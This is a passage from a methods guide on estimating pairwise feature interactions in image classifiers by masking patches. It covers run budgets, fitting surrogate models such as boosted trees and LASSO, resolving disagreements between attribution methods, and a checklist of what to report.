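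With about 5,000 runs, hiding every pair first gives pair interactions with no sampling error and shows what is normal for the image. This misses cases such as three interchangeable dogs, so the next 2,200 runs can use random masks, with boosted trees fitted to the outputs. ProxySHAP without its correction works well for calculating interactions from the trees. Thies and colleagues found that tuning the trees reduced errors substantially. They also found that settings which had often worked well elsewhere did about as well as full tuning when the number of runs was small or medium, and these settings need no extra runs of the network. About 1,000 runs then remain for testing the fit and 600 for checking the strongest suspected interactions.

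Even with 20,000 runs or more, SPEX is a poor choice for a 7×7 grid. Kang and colleagues suggest fitting LASSO directly when there are not too many parts and the interactions are small. They add that LASSO with Fourier terms usually predicts outputs better than regressions with AND terms. With 49 patches, listing every single patch, pair and triple is manageable. The extra runs are better used for more random masks for this regression and for repeating the pair tests with another replacement. Beam search can then be used to find larger sufficient sets. Gradients, if available, can be used to optimise one mask for preservation and another for deletion. SPEX becomes worthwhile with hundreds of patches, where listing every triple is impractical.

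These budgets are for a single image. For a thousand images, the 51-run comparison of single drops with the full drop takes 51,000 runs, while hiding every pair takes 1.2 million. It makes sense to run the comparison on every image and test pairs only on images with a large mismatch. Also testing pairs on a few images without a mismatch would show how often interactions cancel.

Sarpong and Commey's advice for single-feature scores also applies when two methods disagree about a pair. They recommend checking that both methods use the same output and regions, then comparing their replacements, then estimating each method's sampling error with a larger budget. For interactions, the contexts also have to match. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is informative. For example, Fong and colleagues optimise the class score before it is converted to a probability, whereas Shitole and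 colleagues search using the probability, so their sufficient regions could differ for that reason alone.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that give each feature one score. A report on an interaction needs most of the same information, plus some details about the pair:

- the model, the image, the class and the output scale
- the grid or segmentation, and whether the masks have hard or faded edges
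- every replacement tried, including any that made the interaction disappear
- all four outputs, not only the interaction
- the context, or the interaction index and the value of p
- how the investigator found the pair, how many others they tested, and whether the confirming runs were new
- the number of runs, the random seeds and the standard error of any sampled estimate
- the range of interactions among the random pairs
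- R² on unseen masks, if there is a fitted model, and how the masks were drawn

Anyone who reports no interaction should also give the smallest estimate that would have counted as a finding, which was about 0.08 in the earlier example with 4,000 random masks.
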